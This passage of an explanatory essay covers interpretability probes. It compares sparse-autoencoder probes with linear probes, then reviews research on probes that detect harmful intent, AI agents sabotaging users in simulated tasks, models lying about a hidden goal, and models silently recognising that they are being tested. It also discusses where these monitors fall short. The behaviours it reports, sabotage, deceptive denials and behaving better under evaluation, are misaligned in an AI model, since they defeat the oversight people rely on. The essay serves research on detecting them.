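SAE probes also did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. It was like a microarray probe that matches only one version of a gene.

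Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best last-token method on 19.6 percent of them, up from 2.2 percent. But the comparison was unfair, because only the SAE probes could see the whole text. The researchers then gave the rivals a probe that could see it too:

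score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a = softmax(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token *t*. The learned direction *v* determines what the probe reads, and *q* determines how much weight each token gets. If the probe reads 5 and −1 at two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 4.4. When this probe was added to the competing methods, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. Two of the researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked equally hard on the alternative.

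In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a question that matters more for safety, which is whether a user's request is meant to cause harm. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that look harmful. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this second set. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the prompts from other sources.

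A further experiment suggests one reason. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Adapting the SAE to conversations reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. So the part of the activation that the SAE misses must contain some of the information that helps a probe handle new kinds of prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is fairly small. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many things that no short list of latents captures.

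The two studies aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was also the senior researcher on the first. Both used SAEs from before 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE from the previous two years, and the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was well within the noise.

### Looking for something nobody has named

In both studies, the researchers already had labelled answers to their questions, which is where a trained probe is strongest. Golub and colleagues called this task "class prediction" and distinguished it from "class discovery", in which nobody knows the classes yet. To test discovery, they gave the leukaemia profiles to a clustering program without the diagnoses and asked for two groups. One contained 24 ALL samples and one AML sample, the other 10 AML and three ALL. Researchers could almost have discovered the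 distinction from the array data alone. They could not have done so with a set of detectors designed to separate ALL from AML, because designing it requires knowing about both.

SAEs were useful in this way even in the studies that found evidence against them. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so any probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They fixed the dataset before training the probes, so the linear probe's success is partly due to an SAE.

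Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical sentences that often disagreed with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority judgment contradicted the label in 25 percent of cases. The latent often classified the mislabeled sentences correctly. They add that an ordinary probe could also have revealed these problems if somebody had run it over a large collection of text and looked at what it responded to. But someone would have to think of doing that, whereas the latents already come with descriptive labels that people can browse.

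Google DeepMind's team has since changed its priorities to match, and in December 2025 Nanda announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it would give up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that each project should have a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models whose solution would be real progress towards making advanced AI safe. Improving how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations is not such a task, since nobody knows how much a given improvement matters. The essay recommends trying prompting, steering and simple probes before anything complicated. It describes SAEs as still useful for "unsupervised discovery" and credits them with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model.

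Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better here than the simple direction. According to the essay, Lindsey's team differs somewhat from DeepMind's in that it follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and uses a measurable task mainly as a final check.

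A critic replying to the essay thinks that planning research around its expected impact keeps people from making important discoveries, and cites Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have named the uses of their work in advance. The essay concedes that this may be true of some research, and says that part of the field should keep working without such planning. The history of microarrays partly supports both views. The yeast array had no medical purpose, but a clinical signature was of little use to patients if nobody had tested it against the information doctors already had.

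### Probes for sabotage and lies

Trained probes have improved quickly on tasks where somebody can name the danger. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI published *Telling FIBS*, which tests probes that detect when a model states something it believes to be false. It is hard to establish what a model believes, so in most of their training examples the model contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. For example, it might read a file and then misreport its contents. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1 percent are mislabelled.

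Their probes are larger than the linear ones described so far. The largest is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. The researchers also add a question to the transcript, such as whether the model did anything the user hadn't asked for. They fill in the answer "No", record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes". Subtracting one score from the other cancels effects peculiar to that transcript, much as taking the ratio of two dyes cancels effects peculiar to a spot.

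One test used SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated jobs in which an AI agent gets an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task that works against the user. The probe had to distinguish sabotage steps from innocent ones. Its AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best of the language models that read the agent's actions. In a second collection, BashArena, the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences are small, but the probe needs far less computation.

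The language models in this comparison weren't shown the agent's instructions or reasoning, while the activations may contain traces of both. The probe can't have succeeded just by detecting a secret instruction, because the instruction was already present in the harmless steps before the sabotage began, and those steps also counted as negatives. But these agents had been told to commit sabotage, and the activations of an agent that decided to do so without instruction might be different.

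A harder test used lies that no reader could detect from the text. The researchers took two models, one with a particular hidden goal from training and one without it. Both denied having the goal, in transcripts with the same structure, but only the first was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

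How useful those rates are depends on how common lies are, which the AUC doesn't take into account. Here is what the same probe would do with 10,000 denials:

| Share of denials that are lies | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,700 | 150 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 297 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9 | about 300 | 3% |

If one denial in a thousand is a lie, the probe catches nine of the ten lies, but somebody has to look through about 309 alarms to find them. The detector is the same in every row. Researchers usually test on sets that are half positive, so their results resemble the first row, but results in deployment are probably closer to the last.

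The probe works well as a first filter because it reduces 10,000 denials to 300 alarms. A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, would leave about nine lies and nine false alarms, so half of the remaining alarms would be right. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so adding the second would help much less. A person or a language model that reads the transcript is a better second check, although neither could help with the hidden-goal denials, where the text contains no sign of the lie.

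### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Developers usually look for statements such as "this seems to be a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 percent of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent, but the share of conversations in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent.

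A probe might detect the unspoken recognition, but checking the probe requires knowing when the model recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to use the sign in its own answers without mentioning testing in its reasoning, so the sign can serve as the label for when it recognised a test.

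The sign works roughly as intended. It appeared in 5.0 percent of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. That rose to 94.3 percent when the researchers told the model it was being tested, and fell to zero when they told it that it wasn't.

They then tried to predict the sign from the activations with methods built on the original Qwen model, so that no method could have learned what the sign meant. Some of the directions came from contrasting prompts, in which one says that the user is real and the other that the user is an evaluator. Other probes came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test. The researchers also tried the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. These are the AUCs just before the model starts to reason:

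| Texts | Best trained probe | A contrastive direction | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH scores mean little because every prompt in that set begins with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The 0.931 therefore probably reflects the wording. On the other three sets, the contrastive direction did no better than guessing. The medians for the best methods are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and 22 versions of the lens, at the best of 11 positions, after seeing the results.

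It is less clear that the methods failed to detect awareness itself. The sign appears mostly when a prompt looks like an exam question. It is not positively associated with the other kind of awareness the original model expressed, a suspicion that somebody is testing its intentions. A probe could detect that suspicion accurately and still score badly here. The model had also changed since the probes were trained, and moving probes between models often makes them less accurate. On the other hand, Donnelly and colleagues point out that their model relies on obvious cues, and real cases may be more subtle.

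The results differ greatly from those of the hidden-goal test, but the two tests also differ in ways that probably matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on far more examples and asked the model a direct question before reading its activations. A question may bring out information that the model wouldn't otherwise represent then, just as asking about a passage made "past" appear in the Jacobian lens. But asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test may also introduce that idea.

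The contrastive direction failed to predict the sign, but steering with it changed how often the sign appeared. Adding the direction to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and steering the other way cut the share on WildChat from 14.8 to 0.9 percent. A developer could therefore use such a direction to make a model behave less as if it were in a test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, even if the direction can't show which conversations the model took for tests.
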